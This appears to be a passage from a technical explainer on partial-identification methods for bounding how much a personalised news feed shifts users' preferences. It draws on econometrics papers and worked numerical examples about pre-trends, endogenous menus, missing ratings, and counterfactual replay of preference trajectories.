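Rambachan and Roth use the period before adoption to limit how far the trends could have separated afterwards, rather than as a yes-or-no test. In their "relative magnitudes" version, the gap between the groups can change in any later period by at most M̄ times its largest change in any period before adoption. If the gap between future users and non-users widened by one point a month before adoption, then with M̄ = 1, δ₆ lies between −6 and 6 points, and the shift lies in [0.15, 0.27]. With M̄ = 2, the shift lies in [0.09, 0.33]. The breakdown point is M̄ = 3.5.

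Their smoothness version instead limits how much the slope of the difference in trends can change from one period to the next:

|(δ_{t+1} − δ_t) − (δ_t − δ_{t−1})| ≤ M.

If M is zero, the gap keeps widening by exactly one point a month, and the shift is 15 points. If the slope can change by up to 0.2 points each month, the gap can differ from that trend by up to 0.2 × (1 + 2 + … + 6) = 4.2 points by month six, so the shift is between about 11 and 19 points. The relative-magnitudes version treats a widening and a narrowing gap as equally possible, whereas the smoothness version continues the existing trend, so the two can give quite different bounds from the same records.

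Rambachan and Roth advise choosing between them based on what might have made the groups diverge. They suggest relative magnitudes for sudden shocks, and use it to reanalyze a study by Benzarti and Carloni. That study compared French restaurants with other service firms after a cut in restaurants' value-added tax in July 2009. With M̄ = 1, the confidence set for the effect on log profits in 2009 runs from 0.07 to 0.31, and the breakdown value is about 2. But the set for the average effect over the four years starting in 2009 already includes zero at M̄ = 1, because the groups have more time to diverge. The identified set for the second year is twice as wide as for the first.

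Assuming a smooth trend suits slower changes. Lovenheim and Willen studied how US state laws requiring school districts to bargain with teachers' unions affected pupils' employment as adults. The conventional estimate of the effect on women's employment 15 years after a law passed was clearly negative. However, women's employment seems to have been falling relative to the comparison group even before the laws. When Rambachan and Roth extended that trend in a straight line, the estimated effect became positive. Once they let the slope change by about 0.01 percentage points per period, they could no longer rule out zero effect.

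### Right-to-carry laws

These methods build on *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?* (Manski and Pepper, 2018), which studies US laws that entitle people to carry concealed handguns in public. Its bounded-variation assumptions cap how much outcomes can vary over time and between places. For the feed, one could cap how far the users' baseline moves, how much users and non-users differ, or how much their trends differ. For each option, the table compares a cap of zero with a looser cap at month six.

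| What the cap limits | Shift if the cap is zero | Looser cap | Shift under the looser cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the users' baseline since adoption | 0.25 | 12 points | [0.13, 0.37] |
| Difference between users and non-users without the feed | 0.30 | 12 points | [0.18, 0.42] |
| Difference between the two groups' trends since adoption | 0.21 | 6 points | [0.15, 0.27] |

With caps of zero, three analysts would get three different exact answers from the same data, and at most one could be right. The looser caps give ranges that overlap, so anyone who accepts all three can conclude that the shift is between 18 and 27 points.

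Research on gun laws had produced this sort of disagreement. In *Statistical Issues in the Evaluation of the Effects of Right-to-Carry Laws*, Horowitz (2005) observed that estimates conflicted and were sensitive to relatively minor changes in the data and models. He thought non-experimental data were unlikely to settle the matter.

Manski and Pepper examined violent and property crime in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois, basing their caps on the largest differences in trends before the laws took effect. Under the assumptions they considered reasonable, the laws increased some crimes, decreased others, and had effects on still others that varied over time. According to Rambachan and Roth, the crime data covered the whole population of interest, so sampling error can't explain why researchers disagree. Looser caps give wider bounds, which may include zero. Stating the caps lets the two sides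 argue about a specific number, though it doesn't refute Horowitz's pessimism.

### Where a cap could come from

The most direct source for a limit is a panel that follows future users before they adopt the feed. If their average never moved by more than one point a month over three years, a limit of two points a month looks generous. A longer record gives more precise estimates. It also gives differences in trends more time to emerge, as a post on the World Bank blog Development Impact explains. For example, we can learn little from six quiet months about how preferences move in an election year.

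Attitude surveys often go back decades and include such years. But they usually cover the general population, and people who sign up for a new feed may be younger or more changeable. Yearly surveys can also miss short swings. A 12-point rise between two of them might have happened at a point a month or all in one month.

A company could also look at how fast tastes changed without the feed in an earlier cohort of similar people, such as a holdout from a previous launch. This measures drift directly, but over different months and with different news.

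Researchers can also judge a cap by considering what kind of event would exceed it. Rambachan and Roth do this for the bargaining laws, using an earlier finding that a one-standard-deviation improvement in teacher quality raises adult employment by 0.4 percentage points. If changes in teaching caused the difference in trends, an allowance of 0.01 points would correspond to a change in slope of only a fortieth of a standard deviation per period. That is small, so the evidence for an effect is fragile. For the feed, suppose researchers knew that an election campaign typically moves the taste for commentary by five points. To explain the whole 25-point rise, drift would then have to be as strong as five campaigns in six months.

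Rambachan and Roth recommend reporting results for a range of caps, together with the breakdown value, so that readers can apply their own cap. Researchers who report only one cap may be tempted to pick it after seeing which one gives a positive result.

### When the cap fails

A cap based on ordinary months fails if something abrupt happens. The French tax cut coincided with a large recession, which may have hurt restaurants more than the other firms, and by a wider margin than anything in the earlier record. For the feed, a sudden event that moved the baseline 13 points beyond the permitted drift would be enough to make a zero shift possible at month six. One person's divorce or new job barely affects the average, but such events matter if they bring people to the feed. For example, if many users sign up when they start university, their tastes may change quickly with or without the feed.

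A related failure occurs when people adopt the system because of a change already under way. Economists call one example Ashenfelter's dip. The earnings of people who join training programmes fall before they enrol and recover afterwards, so the programme appears to cause a recovery that would have happened anyway. Similarly, readers might sign up for the feed just as they are becoming interested in politics. The 45% would then have been measured during a rapid rise, and a cap based on months of slower change would be too tight.

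In such cases, Rambachan and Roth suggest limiting the rebound relative to the dip before it. If the users' taste for commentary dipped five points just before they signed up, an analyst could allow it to recover five points on top of the usual drift. The baseline at month six would then be at most 0.62, and the shift at least 0.08.

The method also fails without records from before exposure. If the first survey is at month three, the cone bounds only how much the feed's influence has grown since then. Without a pre-exposure value, the baseline at any single date could again be anything from 0 to 1. Difference-in-differences has the same weakness because it also requires data on where the users started.

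### Limiting hidden self-selection

When there are no early records, researchers can instead limit how strongly people's unobserved tastes affect whether they sign up. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (Dorn and Yap, 2024) describes several sensitivity parameters of this kind. Their values range from one that is equivalent to assuming no hidden self-selection to one that gives the worst-case bounds.

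Matthew Masten and Alexandre Poirier's parameter, c, limits how much the probability of treatment can depend on the unobserved outcome. In the example, 60% of people use the feed. If c is 0.10, between 50% and 70% of the people who would prefer plain reporting without the feed use it, and the same range applies to those who would prefer commentary.

Of the 40 non-users, 24 prefer plain reporting. At least half of everyone with that baseline taste must be users, so at least 24 of the 60 users have it, and at most 36 would have preferred commentary without the feed. The other 16 non-users prefer commentary, so by the same reasoning at least 16 users would have preferred it without the feed. The users' baseline preference for commentary is therefore between 27% and 60%, and their average shift is between 10 and 43 points.

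The breakdown point is about 0.17. In the drift world, where the feed changes nobody, 18 of the 42 people who prefer plain reporting are users, or 43%, which is 17 points below the overall rate of 60%. Zhiqiang Tan's alternative parameter limits the odds of signing up instead of the probability. The odds are 18 to 24 in this group, half the overall odds of 60 to 40, so the breakdown point for that parameter is a factor of two.

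Loosening c can widen the bounds abruptly. In one of Dorn and Yap's simulations, where the outcome has no maximum or minimum, the bounds become infinitely wide once c passes 0.1. A yes-or-no preference avoids this problem, but researchers still have to justify their choice of c.

Recorded traits can help analysts judge the limit c. Earlier, adjusting for reading habits alone raised the estimated baseline from 40% to 60%, the highest value that c = 0.10 allows. An analyst who applies this limit to the unadjusted figures therefore assumes that no other trait makes users keener on commentary than expected from their reading habits.

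## When preferences are read from choices the system arranged

So far, researchers have learned which users prefer commentary by asking them. Companies more often infer preferences from clicks, purchases or ratings, which depend partly on the slate, the list of items the system offers a user (economists call it a menu). A personalised feed picks slates to suit its users' tastes, so a log of their choices reflects both what users want and what the feed showed them.

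Suppose the news feed's log shows that 42 of the 60 users opened commentary on their last visit. That is 70%, the same as in the questionnaire. But 15 of the 60 had a slate with commentary and sport but no plain reporting, and 12 of those 15 opened commentary. Their clicks suggest that they like commentary better than sport, but give no evidence of how they compare it with plain reporting.

### A restaurant that looks like a decoy

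Theories of choice usually compare what people pick from different menus as if the menus had been assigned at random, which Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, calls a hidden randomised trial. They assume that menus are exogenous, meaning that the people who see one menu have the same mix of tastes as the people who see another. A platform that personalises its menus violates this assumption.

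Wang's example is a delivery platform with three restaurants. Aki sells sushi, Bella Napoli sells pizza, and Chiyo sells high-end sushi that nobody orders online. Half the customers like Aki best and half like Bella Napoli best, and everyone ranks Chiyo last. The platform adds Chiyo to the feeds of people whose past orders suggest sushi, so 90% of the sushi lovers see it and 10% of the pizza lovers do. Out of every 100 customers, the analyst sees these orders:

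| Feed | Aki | Bella Napoli | Chiyo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aki and Bella Napoli | 5 | 45 | not shown | 50 |
| All three | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 |

Aki's share is 0.1 without Chiyo in the feed and 0.9 with it, but Chiyo had no influence on anyone's order. The difference only looks like a decoy effect, in which an unattractive option makes a similar one more appealing.

Wang proves that any pattern of choices can come from rational people with fixed preferences if the platform decides who sees which menu. For each combination of menu and chosen item, Wang imagines a group of people who like that item best, makes the group as large as the data require, and supposes that the platform showed them that menu. Together, these groups reproduce the data exactly.

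We therefore can't conclude from a log of this kind alone that a slate distorted anyone's choice. But the theorem assumes one choice per person. If a reader chooses differently from the same slate in January and July, a fixed ranking can't explain both choices, though we can't tell from the log what changed her mind.

### What everyone would choose from the same menu

Wang proposes estimating ρ*(a | A), the share of the whole population who would choose item a if everyone saw menu A. Write d(B, b) for the share of all people who saw menu B and chose b from it. The sharp bounds on ρ*(a | A) are

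lower bound = Σ d(B, a), over all menus B that include everything in A,

upper bound = 1 − Σ d(B, b), over all menus B that include a, and all items b in both A and B other than a.

The lower bound counts people who chose a when everything in A was available, since they would also choose it from A alone. The upper bound leaves out people who chose something else in A when a was available.

In the restaurant example, 50 customers chose Aki when Bella Napoli was available (5 from the two-restaurant feed and 45 from the full feed), and the other 50 chose Bella Napoli when Aki was available. If everyone saw the two-restaurant feed, Aki's share would be exactly 0.5. If everyone saw the full feed, the 45 who chose Aki from it would do so again, but the 5 who chose Aki from the two-restaurant feed might prefer Chiyo, so Aki's share is in [0.45, 0.50]. Adding Chiyo can't have increased Aki's share,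 which rules out the decoy effect.

This calculation needs the number of people who saw each menu, which analysts often discard. If only 1% of customers had seen all three restaurants and the observed shares were still 0.1 and 0.9, Aki's share from the full feed would be between about 0.01 and 0.11. The 0.9 share would then describe only that 1%, a highly selected group.

The same figures show how strongly the platform matched menus to tastes. Of the customers who would choose Aki from the full feed, between 90% (0.45/0.50) and 100% (0.45/0.45) saw that feed, compared with half of all customers. We can conclude that the algorithm steered these customers to the full feed without making any assumption about the algorithm.

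For the news feed, the item of interest is commentary, and the menu is commentary and plain reporting. Of the 60 users, 45 had both on their slates, and of those, 30 opened commentary and 15 opened plain reporting. If everyone saw both, the share choosing commentary would be between 30/60 and 45/60, or [0.50, 0.75]. The interval's width, 0.25, is the share of users whose slates left out plain reporting.

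An assumption about the feed can narrow this range. Suppose the feed leaves out plain reporting mainly for people who seem unlikely to open it, so that the 15 users would choose commentary at least as often as the other 45. Then at least two-thirds of all users would choose commentary, and the range shrinks to [0.67, 0.75]. The assumption resembles monotone treatment selection, except that it concerns who sees a slate instead of who uses the feed.

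### Using several markets to find a single value

With data from several markets, Wang can replace the bounds with exact values under two further assumptions. One is that the platform assigns menus by the same rule everywhere. The other is that a person's chance of seeing a menu depends only on which item they would choose from it. Write γ(A, a) for that chance. In market m,

d_m(A, a) = γ(A, a) · ρ*_m(a | A).

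Within each market, the shares ρ*_m must add up to 1, so

Σ d_m(A, a) / γ(A, a) = 1, over all items a in A.

Each market supplies one equation, and each item on the menu adds one unknown γ. The method therefore needs at least as many markets as items, and tastes must differ enough between markets to keep the equations independent.

Take the two-restaurant feed again. In the original city, 5% of all customers see it and order from Aki, and 45% see it and order from Bella Napoli. In another of Wang's made-up cities, the figures are 6% and 36%. The equations are

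0.05/γ_Aki + 0.45/γ_Bella = 1 and 0.06/γ_Aki + 0.36/γ_Bella = 1,

and the only solution is γ_Aki = 0.1 and γ_Bella = 0.9. In the new city, 0.06/0.1 = 60% of customers therefore prefer Aki to Bella Napoli, even though only 14% of those who see this feed order from Aki. The feed with all three restaurants would require a third city.

A platform that tests different rules in different cities breaks the assumption of a common rule. A news feed might easily break the other assumption if it also uses how long people stay, because two readers who would both open commentary can then have different chances of seeing the same slate. Such failures sometimes show up in the data, for example as a γ above 1, but the data don't show which assumption is wrong.

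### Menus that nobody has seen

An older problem is predicting choices from a menu that does not appear in the data. In *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, Manski (2007) uses observed choices to narrow down the possible mixes of preference types in the population, then bounds what that population would choose from the new menu. Molinari explains that Manski assumes the types are independent of the menus people saw and finds the bounds by linear programming.

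Suppose, with invented figures, that a feed gives each reader one of two slates at random. When the slate is commentary and plain reporting, 70% choose commentary. When it is plain reporting and sport, 60% choose plain reporting. The share who would choose commentary from all three is at most 70%, because the other 30% prefer plain reporting to commentary. It is at least 30%, because at least that many (70% + 60% − 100%) must rank commentary above plain reporting and plain reporting above sport.

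Now suppose the feed chose each reader's slate to suit that reader, and half the readers saw each slate. Wang's method, which also works for unseen menus, then gives only the bounds [0, 0.85]. The recorded shares in Wang's problem describe only the people the platform selected for each menu, whereas in Manski's they describe the whole population and the difficulty is extending them to a new menu.

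Assuming a particular distribution of tastes would give a single prediction, but it may be a poor one. Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, recall a well-known example about the multinomial logit, a standard model of choice. Commuters choose equally often between a car and a blue bus, and a red bus then appears that is otherwise identical to the blue one. The red bus should mostly take passengers from the blue bus, but the model predicts that the car's share will fall from a half to a third. (The estimator that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues published in 2022 also relies on a known model of how users choose.)

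Scheid and colleagues instead leave the distribution of tastes unspecified and estimate bounds, for example to predict what viewers would watch if a streaming service added certain titles. They warn that approximating the possible tastes by a finite grid can make the bounds too narrow. They also assume that people's tastes are independent of the menus they see, so Wang's criticism applies wherever a service personalises its menus.

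### Current tastes, not changes in taste

Wang's model gives each person one fixed ranking. The bounds therefore describe users' tastes when the log was made, including any effect the feed had already had on them. If the feed has given half its readers a taste for commentary, ρ* counts them the same as any other readers. Comparing a January log with a July log would bound the change in tastes, but that change would still include drift. Wang leaves for future work recommenders that learn from past choices and adjust their menus, as most do.

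The model also assumes that people consider everything on the menu and pick what they like best. A reader who never scrolled down to the plain report didn't reject it. Molinari notes that even if everyone has the same ranking, their choices don't fully reveal it without strong restrictions on which options they notice. People also open articles out of habit or because of a headline, and regret it. If up to 6 of the 60 users opened an article other than the one they prefer, the range of [0.50, 0.75] widens to [0.40, 0.85].

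### Ratings that are missing because of the opinion itself

Ratings seem to express an opinion more directly than clicks, but most users never leave a rating, and whether they do may depend on their opinion. People with extreme views are often the most likely to review a product.

In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) start from the worst-case bounds on the average rating. For ratings from 1 to M, the width of these bounds is (M − 1) times the share of missing ratings. If 30% of users rate the feed's commentary and their average is 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, the average over all users could be anywhere from 1.96 to 4.76.

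The researchers narrow such bounds with a measurement F, which they call a weak shadow variable, that exists for everyone, including people who left no rating. Let R be whether someone leaves a rating, Y the rating they gave or would have given, and X their recorded characteristics. F must be independent of R given Y and X. For instance, a language model could read a customer's chat with a help desk and judge whether it solved the problem. The judgement may be inaccurate or biased, as long as, among customers with the same opinion and recorded characteristics, its errors don't depend on whether they left a rating.

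A small invented example shows how an unreliable measurement can help. Of 100 users, 40 say whether they like commentary, and 30 of them do. A language model labels 80% of those 30 as liking it, and wrongly labels 20% of the other 10 the same way. Among the 60 users who didn't answer, it labels 24 as liking commentary. If L of these 60 really like it, then

0.8L + 0.2(60 − L) = 24,

so L is 20. In total, 50 of the 100 users like commentary, compared with 75% of those who answered. Without the model's labels, the number could be anything from 30 to 90.

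With five possible ratings, a yes-or-no label gives too few equations to determine the average exactly, so the researchers use linear programming to bound it.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com. The bounds were 0.23 points wide on average, compared with 2.05 without the language models' measurements. The midpoints estimated the true average with about 41% less error than standard methods did.

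However, the missing ratings in this test were artificial. Independent annotators had rated every conversation, and language models playing customers with different personas then determined how likely each customer was to leave a rating. Real customers may withhold ratings for reasons the personas don't capture.

Asking a model, as a neutral auditor, the narrow question of whether the conversation resolved the issue worked better than asking it to imitate the customer. Imitation could predict the rating better, but it also picked up traits that affect whether someone leaves a rating at all, which breaks the independence condition. The news feed's own prediction of a user's taste may be a poor shadow variable for the same reason, since it draws on how actively she uses the feed, and active users are probably more willing to answer questions. Researchers can't test the condition when ratings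 are actually missing, but Chen and colleagues provide a version of the bounds that allows limited violations.

### What survey scales leave open

Questionnaires avoid the problem of personalised slates, but most of their answers are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Suppose all readers would be indifferent to commentary without the feed, but with the feed half dislike it and half like it. If "dislike", "indifferent" and "like" count as 1, 2 and 3, the average shift is zero. Counting "like" as 4 makes the shift +0.5, and counting it as 2.5 makes the shift −0.25, although both scorings keep the answers in the same order.

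The average shifts in the same direction under every scoring that keeps the answers in order only if the feed never raises the share of answers at or above one level while lowering the share at or above another. Even then, the size of the shift depends on the scoring. The yes-or-no measure used for the news feed avoids this problem because a share of readers can be calculated without scoring answers, but it misses changes in how strongly readers feel.

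A system may also change how people use the scale. After six months of reading fierce columnists, a reader may come to consider herself only mildly interested in commentary, although her taste hasn't changed. Or a feed that mixes opinion with news may lead her to call an opinion piece plain reporting. Random assignment doesn't remove this error, because it arises only in the group with the feed.

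Small errors of this kind can make the sign of the shift uncertain. The paid offer gave bounds of [0.03, 0.37] on the usual users' shift. If up to 3 of the 60 users changed their answer without changing their taste, the share who really prefer commentary is between 65% and 75%. The shift is then in [−0.02, 0.42], even if the baseline bounds are correct.

Researchers can check whether people's use of the scale has changed by asking everyone to rate the same fictional readers, though this helps only if people judge those readers by the standard they apply to themselves. Researchers can also have people with and without the feed choose from the same fixed slate of real articles, which measures ρ* directly and requires no scale.

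### Adding the two kinds of uncertainty

The induced shift is now a difference between two uncertain quantities. If the share of users who currently prefer commentary is in [p_L, p_U] and their baseline is in [b_L, b_U], their average shift is in

[p_L − b_U, p_U − b_L].

The interval's width is the sum of the two widths. The table combines baseline bounds from earlier sections with three measurements of current taste. This relies on the assumption that choosing commentary over plain reporting means the same as preferring it in the questionnaire.

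| Basis for the baseline | Questionnaire: 70% | Clicks: 50% to 75% | Clicks, with the assumption about slates: 67% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | [−0.30, 0.70] | [−0.50, 0.75] | [−0.33, 0.75] |
| Monotone treatment selection | [−0.30, 0.30] | [−0.50, 0.35] | [−0.33, 0.35] |
| Paid offer to leave | [0.03, 0.37] | [−0.17, 0.42] | [0, 0.42] |
| Drift of at most 2 points a month | [0.13, 0.37] | [−0.07, 0.42] | [0.10, 0.42] |

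With clicks alone, neither the paid offer nor the limit on drift is enough to show that the feed moved users towards commentary. If the assumption about slates is added, the limit on drift is again enough to show this, but the paid offer still is not.

Subtracting the endpoints of the baseline's range from those of the current share's range gives bounds on the shift that are too wide if an assumption links the two shares. Monotone treatment response, for example, implies that the baseline can't exceed the current share, whatever that share is. Combined with monotone treatment selection and the clicks, it puts the shift in [0, 0.35]. An analyst who subtracted the earlier baseline range of [0.40, 0.70] would get [−0.20, 0.35], which includes negative shifts that the assumptions rule out. Errors can also cancel in the subtraction. If people overstate their liking for plain reporting by five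 points with or without the feed, the difference is unaffected.

The measurement gap is usually easier to close than the baseline gap. The company could put plain reporting on the slates of the 15 users who didn't see it and record what they open, which would take one visit.

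## One user's path and the share of users shifted

Suppose researchers run an ideal experiment, in which everyone keeps to the assigned condition and answers accurately. They find that 70% of users given the news feed prefer commentary, compared with 50% of those not given it. The average induced shift is exactly 20 percentage points, but the researchers still don't know how many users the feed shifted, or whether it shifted any particular user.

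### The overlap nobody observes

No user in the experiment was in both groups, so the researchers know that 70% of users would prefer commentary with the feed and 50% would prefer it without the feed, but not what share would prefer it in both cases. If that share is q, the feed moved 0.70 − q of users towards commentary and 0.50 − q away from it.

The Fréchet-Hoeffding inequalities limit the overlap between any two groups A and B:

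max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

Two groups can't share more members than the smaller group has. If their sizes add up to more than the whole population, they must share at least the excess. Here q is between 0.20 and 0.50, so the feed moved between 20% and 50% of users towards commentary and between 0% and 30% away from it. For every additional user it moved away, it must have moved another towards commentary, since the average shift is fixed at 20 points. In total, it changed the preferences of between 20% and 80% of its users.

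Case B in the earlier table, where the feed changed half its users, has an overlap of 35%. This is 0.70 × 0.50, the overlap we would see if people's taste with the feed were unrelated to their taste without it. Most of us would expect a positive relation, because a person who enjoys an argument probably enjoys it with or without the feed. If the relation isn't negative, q is at least 0.35, and the feed moved at most 35% of users towards commentary and at most 15% away. The experiment can't test this assumption, and it could fail for a feed that gives people so much of what they like that they tire of it.

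Researchers might give each user three months on the feed and three months off it, then compare her answers from the two periods. This works only if her taste would otherwise have stayed the same and the first three months had no lasting effect, the two conditions Holland set out for before-and-after comparisons. The experiment on X suggests that the second condition often fails, since people who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts it had led them to follow.

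### Narrowing the range with what was known beforehand

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) studies the same problem for changes to online platforms and social programmes. It focuses on the "fraction negatively affected", the share of people for whom a change turns a good outcome into a bad one.

When the outcome is a taste, someone has to decide which taste counts as bad. If a taste for plain reporting counts as bad, the fraction negatively affected is the share of users whom the feed moved from commentary to plain reporting. An editor who worries about a growing taste for commentary would swap the labels and measure the share the feed moved towards commentary.

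Kallus narrows the range by using characteristics X that researchers recorded before the experiment. Write μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) for the shares who prefer commentary with and without the feed among people with characteristics X. The sharp bounds on the share moved away are

lower bound = E[max(μ₀(X) − μ₁(X), 0)],

upper bound = E[min(μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X))].

These are the Fréchet-Hoeffding limits for each kind of person, averaged over all kinds. Suppose 70 of every 100 users often read opinion pieces before the feed existed and 30 seldom did. The following results are invented.

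| Reading before the feed | Users | Prefer commentary with the feed | Prefer commentary without it | Moved away | Moved towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often read opinion pieces | 70 | 64 | 39 | 0 to 6 | 25 to 31 |
| Seldom read them | 30 | 6 | 11 | 5 to 11 | 0 to 6 |
| All users | 100 | 70 | 50 | 5 to 17 | 25 to 37 |

The overall figures are still 70% and 50%, but the feed must now have changed between 30% and 54% of users, rather than 20% to 80%. At least 5 users moved away from commentary. Monotone treatment response is therefore false for these users, though this could not be seen from the overall average.

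Kallus also proves that, for a change that applies to everyone, the data determine the fraction exactly only if, within practically every group, all members would have the same outcome under at least one of the two conditions. For example, if none of the 30 people who seldom read opinion pieces preferred commentary with the feed, but 11 would have preferred it without the feed, the feed must have moved exactly 11 of them away from commentary. Recorded characteristics rarely predict taste that well, so more detailed records usually narrow the range without reducing it to a single number.

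The groups must be defined using information from before the experiment, because the feed may influence what people read during it. Small groups also give noisy estimates of μ₁ and μ₀, which affects the bounds. Kallus provides an estimation method that still gives valid, though wider, bounds when an analyst gets much of this wrong. The table suggests why this is possible. Among people who seldom read opinion pieces, the number moved away can be at most 11 (those who would like commentary without the feed) and at most 24 (those who don't like it with the feed). An analyst who mistakenly used 24 would get an upper limit of 30 for all users, which is higher than necessary but still valid.

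A company that wanted to encourage a taste for commentary might withdraw the feed from the 30 people who seldom read opinion pieces, because on average the feed reduces their taste for commentary. Each group would then have the condition that suits the company's aim better on average, but up to 6 people in each group could still be in the wrong condition for that aim. Kallus shows that data can never rule out that such a policy is right for everyone, but can hardly ever prove that it is.

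### The chance that the feed changed one reader

A reader who now prefers commentary may want to know whether she would have done so without the feed, which is close to the "but for" question that courts ask about a cause. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that a user who now has a preference would not have had it without the system. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published bounds on probabilities of this kind in 2000. With an ideal experiment, the bounds on PN follow directly from the overlap. Of every 100 users, 70 prefer commentary with the feed, and the feed moved between 20 and 50 of these 70 towards it. If we pick one of the 70 at random, PN is between 20/70 and 50/70, or [0.29, 0.71]. In general, with p₁ for the share who have the preference with the system and p₀ for the share without it,

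max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁.

Monotone treatment response assumes that the feed moved nobody away from commentary, so it moved exactly 20 users towards commentary and PN is 0.29. This single value is the lowest in the range, so a company defending itself against a complaint would have an obvious reason to make the assumption. If we assume only that tastes with and without the feed are not negatively related, PN is between 0.29 and 0.50.

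The bounds on PN depend on a user's earlier reading. For people who had often read opinion pieces, PN is between 25/64 and 31/64, or [0.39, 0.48]. For people who had seldom read them, it is between 0/6 and 6/6, or [0, 1], so the experiment provides no information about whether the feed caused such a reader's taste.

A regular reader of opinion pieces can therefore quote [0.29, 0.71] as a user of the feed or [0.39, 0.48] as a user with her reading habits. Both ranges are correct because each describes a group she belongs to. Her own induced shift is either 0 or 1, and her answer to another question about her habits could change the range again.

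These figures also rely on knowing that the users' baseline is exactly 50%. The earlier methods only gave a range for it, which makes PN less certain, as the table shows.

| Basis for the baseline | PN | PN if the feed moved nobody away |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Drift of at most 2 points a month | [0.19, 0.96] | [0.19, 0.53] |
| Paid offer to leave | [0.14, 0.86] | [0.14, 0.52] |
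| Ideal experiment | [0.29, 0.71] | 0.29 |

For the paid offer, the calculation uses the groups of leavers and stayers. Among the 40 leavers, 26 prefer commentary with the feed and 20 without it, so the feed moved between 6 and 20 of them towards commentary. It may also have moved anywhere from none to all of the 16 stayers who prefer commentary. In total, the feed moved between 6 and 36 of the 42 users who prefer commentary with it.

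PN for July also leaves out the earlier months. Suppose the shares are 70% and 50% in every month, and our reader prefers commentary in all six. If tastes never change, the probability that the feed altered her preference at some point is the same as for a single month, between 0.29 and 0.71. If each month's tastes are independent of the last, that probability is at least 1 − 0.71⁶, or about 0.87. Real tastes fall somewhere between these two cases, but we can't tell where from monthly averages.

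### Replaying a reader's history

A log of everything a reader saw and chose contains much more information about her than a questionnaire in July. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 estimator uses such a log to simulate how her preferences would have developed if she had used a different recommender from the start.

It describes each item by a vector x and her preferences by a vector u. The value of an item to her is the product uᵀx, which is larger the more closely the two point in the same direction. Her chance of choosing an item from a slate is proportional to exp(β·uᵀx), where a higher β means that she picks her favourites more consistently. The estimator treats this choice model as known and learns from the log how preferences change. It works in three steps:

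1. *Infer where she started.* A neural network takes her later slates and choices and gives a probability distribution over her initial preferences. Nobody recorded those preferences, so the training uses her first choice instead: a good distribution, combined with the choice model, should predict it. Bayes' rule then adds the information from the first choice itself.
2. *Learn how preferences move.* A second network takes the estimated starting point and her history up to a given date, and predicts her next preferences. Its training again relies on the choices she actually made.
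3. *Replay her history.* The simulation begins with the estimated starting point and an empty history. The other recommender produces a slate, the network predicts her preferences, and the program draws a choice at random from the resulting probabilities. It adds the slate and the choice to her history and repeats the process. The average over many runs is the estimate.

Without the first step, the simulation would have to start from her current preferences and would count the recommender's earlier influence as her own taste.

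As the alternative in their experiments, Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that shows random slates to stand in for having no system. Because its slates always contain the same mix of items, they could skip part of the third step and train the network to predict preferences without simulating the choices.

### How well the replay worked

They tested the estimator on simulated users because nobody knows real users' true preferences. Preferences were represented as directions on a circle, and the simulated users tended to adopt preferences that would let them better enjoy the content they expected to see. The dataset contained 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, with 7,500 used for training and 2,500 for testing.

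Carroll and colleagues compared the learned model with an "oracle", an exact calculation that uses the true rules by which preferences change. The learned model came close to the oracle at predicting a user's preferences one step ahead, even with a somewhat wrong choice model. It did less well at estimating what the same users would have preferred with random slates, which is the task that matters here. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because the estimate of where each user started is only approximate and the data came from a different recommender.

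They also trained recommenders to maximise long-term engagement, with and without a penalty for shifting preferences. With the penalty, a recommender was also rewarded for choosing items that users would have valued with their initial preferences and with the preferences they would have developed under random slates. We can measure each recommender's influence by taking the total value of the chosen items to its users and subtracting the value the same items would have had under the random-slate preferences. The table gives this gap, calculated from the reported totals, each of which can range from −10 to 10.

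| Recommender | True gap | Gap according to the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the simulated users | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Penalty, trained on the simulated users | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalty, trained on the learned model | 1.05 | 1.37 |

Without the penalty, the recommender changed users' preferences so much that, on average, they would have disliked its choices if they had been shown random slates instead. The penalty removed most of the gap between how much users liked the choices and how much they would have liked them after random slates, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a drop of about 30%, though the paper calls it slight.

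The learned model was less successful at measuring the shifts. It correctly estimated smaller gaps for the recommenders with a penalty than for those without one, but it ranked the two recommenders within each group in the wrong order. It also estimated the largest shift at less than half its actual size and overestimated the small ones. An engineer could use it to flag a suspicious recommender before release. But errors of this size would be serious in a claim about how far a recommender had moved its users, and nobody could detect them on real users.

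### What turns the range into one answer

Unlike the bounds on PN, the replay gives one distribution of preferences for each date. Several assumptions make this possible.

The choice model is the most important assumption. If a reader begins to open more commentary, her taste may have changed, or she may have become less careful about what she opens. The estimator can separate these explanations only because it takes the link between taste and choice as given. Carroll and colleagues consider some such assumption almost unavoidable, and say an analyst could notice a wrong choice model because it tends to predict choices worse. However, they accept that different distributions of preferences can produce exactly the same choices. In the experiments, the network's predictions were limited to mixtures of a few bell-shaped curves on the circle. This restriction was enough to recover the right preferences,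 but it may not be enough for real tastes.

The data also suited the question, because half of the simulated histories came from a recommender that showed the random mix 80% of the time. The model's data therefore included conditions close to the hypothetical ones it had to make predictions for. A feed that has always personalised its slates provides much less evidence of this kind.

The replay also assumes, less visibly, that a reader's luck with the feed is independent of her luck without it. It uses her record to work out where she began, but from then on it draws new chance events. Suppose she likes commentary now because a colleague recommended a columnist to her in March. The colleague would have done so without the feed too, but the replay discards the recommendation and draws new events for that month. If all users had started out alike in the ideal experiment, the replay would give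 every one of them a 50% chance of preferring commentary without the feed, whatever they prefer now. PN would then be 0.50, which the data support no better than any other value in the range [0.29, 0.71].

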